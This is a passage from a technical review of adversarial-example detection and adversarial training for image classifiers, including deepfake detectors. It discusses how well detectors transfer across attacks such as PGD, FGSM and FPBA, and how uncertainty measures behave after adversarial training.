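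$$\ell(f(u), r) - \ell(g(u), y) + 0.05\, G(u, r)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. The first term makes the classifier choose $r$, and the second makes the verifier lose the correct label. The third, $G$, makes the classifier's internal activity resemble that of a genuine member of class $r$. To define that resemblance, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 internal activations per class that best separate genuine members from adversarial examples aimed at the class. They call this set of activations the class's signature.

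The verifier then learns to give $u$ its correct label. In use, the detector's score is one minus the verifier's probability for the label the classifier chose. The detector does not use the signatures at that stage.

Nearly all of the verifier's advantage over other detectors comes from these adaptive examples. The signatures lowered its AUROC by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on SVHN, probably because the third term gives the attack an extra objective, so the examples challenge the verifier less. So examples that look more realistic inside the network were not better training data for detection.

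The verifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was almost the same against PGD, APGD and an attack that starts from AutoAttack's output. These attacks share the same distance measure, budget and goal, so they cover a narrow range of attacks. The verifier did much worse on CIFAR-10 against an attack measured by L2 distance.

### Detectors that need only one attack

Some detectors trained on one attack also detect many others, which weakens the case for training on varied attacks. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP to tell clean photographs of faces from attacked ones. They kept CLIP's original weights and trained only a small added network and the vectors that represent the wording of its text descriptions. They reason that CLIP has already learned what natural images look like, so it needs few examples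 of anything else.

They trained the detector on each of eight attacks in turn and tested it on all eight. Accuracy was at least 97.6% in every pairing that did not involve TIPIM, an attack developed for face recognition. Accuracy on TIPIM was 94.5% after training on FGSM alone and 96.5% after training on BIM alone.

These accuracies need careful interpretation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for clean and attacked images, and it was only 84.4% for the detector trained on FGSM and tested on TIPIM. That score and the detector's accuracy are consistent with a test set in which about 7% of the images were clean and nearly all the errors were missed attacks. On such a test set, a detector that flagged every image would be about 93% accurate. The CLIP detector would have missed only about 6% of the TIPIM images, which is still a good result, but over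 four in ten of the images it passed as clean would be attacks.

The eight attacks are also similar. Seven are FGSM or variations on it, and none is a minimum-distance attack. If a detector transfers from PGD to BIM, that is weak evidence that it would transfer from PGD to DeepFool.

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes Carlini–Wagner in a similar test. The detector computes 51 numbers from each image, most of them describing its frequencies and the direction and strength of its edges, and passes them to a simple classifier with at most about 30,000 parameters. When the training and test attacks matched, accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75%. When they differed, it ranged from 86.2% to 99.6%.

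Both detectors use only the image, not the attacked classifier's confidence. That may be why they transfer between attacks, since attacks that produce very different uncertainty can still leave similar traces in the pixels. But it also means these results can't show whether a detector based on uncertainty would transfer. Gong and colleagues had found poor transfer between FGSM and JSMA with another detector that used only pixels, so ignoring the classifier does not guarantee transfer.

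### Training the classifier itself

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the classifier's training data. It aims to make attacks fail rather than to detect the ones that succeed. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested it on five networks that classify pictures of faces as real or fake. Although these networks are called deepfake detectors, here they are the classifiers under attack.

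The attacks were PGD, FGSM and FPBA, which alters an image's frequencies as well as its pixels. Attacked images always made up 20% of the training data, divided equally among the attacks in use. Adding an attack therefore increased the variety of attacked images without increasing their quantity, which makes this a cleaner test of variety than Phantomware's.

The networks were trained on one collection of faces, FaceForensics++. The table shows the percentage of attacked images they mislabelled from that collection and from Celeb-DF-V2, which was made with a different face-swapping method. The attacker prepared the images on a network of either the same design as the target or a different one.

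| Attacks used in training | Same collection, same design | Same collection, other design | New collection, same design | New collection, other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| All three | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three, made on all five networks | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

More varied training attacks helped a lot on faces like those used in training. Using several networks to make the attacks mattered most when the attacker's network differed from the target network. On the new collection, every version in the table did worse than the network with no adversarial training. All the networks did slightly worse there than guessing, which would mislabel 50% of the images. The mislabelled images include those that a network would have got wrong without an attack.

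PGD training lowered the average success rate of the three attacks from 85.7% to 20.2%. Serrano and colleagues give the starting figure as 99.6%, but that is the rate for the PGD attack alone.

The harder test leaves one attack out of the training. The next table shows the results for an attacker who uses the same design as the target. The figures for training on one other attack are averages over the five networks.

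| Attack left out | No adversarial training | Trained on one other attack | Trained on both others | New collection: none → both others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 50.6 (FGSM), 52.3 (FPBA) | 29.7 | 65.1 → 68.1 |
| FGSM | 71.7 | 31.1 (PGD), 32.1 (FPBA) | 29.7 | 48.4 → 55.5 |
| FPBA | 85.8 | 29.5 (PGD), 43.4 (FGSM) | 35.7 | 45.5 → 64.1 |

Training on two attacks greatly improved detection of PGD but barely improved detection of FGSM. Training on PGD alone worked better against FPBA than training on PGD and FGSM together. A second attack takes up half of the attacked images in the training set, so it can displace more useful ones. The benefit of variety therefore depends on which attacks a designer combines, even if the underlying images stay the same.

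Serrano and colleagues made all their test attacks against the original networks, not the retrained ones. They call the same-design case a white-box attack, but the 1.1% result only shows that the retrained networks resist images made to fool the original ones. An attacker with access to the new weights could do much better.

#### What this does to uncertainty

The deepfake results show how often the networks gave wrong labels, but not how confident they were in them. Adversarial training may well lower that confidence when an attack succeeds. If training moves the decision boundary further from ordinary images, an attack with the same budget won't get as far past it, and PCS is usually lower close to the boundary.

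A classifier can resist more attacks after adversarial training without its uncertainty becoming a better sign of error. Suppose it first labels 40 of 100 attacked images correctly, each with a PCS of 0.9, and gets 60 wrong, each with a PCS of 0.6. Every mistake looks less certain than every correct answer. After adversarial training, it labels 60 correctly with a PCS of 0.5 and gets 40 wrong with a PCS of 0.6. It is now more accurate, but every mistake looks more certain than every correct answer. Anyone using uncertainty to catch the remaining attacks therefore has to measure how well it separates mistakes from correct answers, as well as accuracy.

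### Training on uncertainty patterns

None of these training studies selects inputs by their combination of PCS and VRO. The four specialists come closest because their attack objectives favour either near-ties or confident mistakes, but those objectives do not control VRO. Phantomware places malware among harmless programs to produce confident mistakes, but does not measure how stable the network's answer is. Hu and colleagues retrained classifiers on data that included near-ties and confident mistakes, but they were studying which images to label and did not train a detector.

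KuK could supply the missing data. A fair experiment would train a detector on KuK images from one set of seeds, test it on clean images, common attacks and KuK images from other seeds, and report misses and false alarms separately.

The outcome is largely predictable for a detector that sees only PCS and VRO. If trained only on KuK's 615 images for the NIN network, such a detector could learn to flag every image with a high PCS and pass every image with a low one. That rule would classify 583 of the 615 images (95%) correctly, but it would misclassify most ordinary clean photographs and common attacks.

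Mixing in the common data does not solve the problem. KuK's 165 confident and stable adversarial examples for NIN fall in the same region of high PCS and low VRO as most of the 9,000 common benign images. A detector that knows only that an image is in this region makes the fewest errors by labeling everything there benign, so it would miss all 165, however long it trained. With the exact values, it could draw a finer boundary within the region, since KuK's examples have a higher average VRO than clean images on NIN. On MobileNet, however, the two averages are almost equal, so the detector would need a signal other than PCS and VRO, such as traces in the pixels or unusual internal features, before more varied training data could help.
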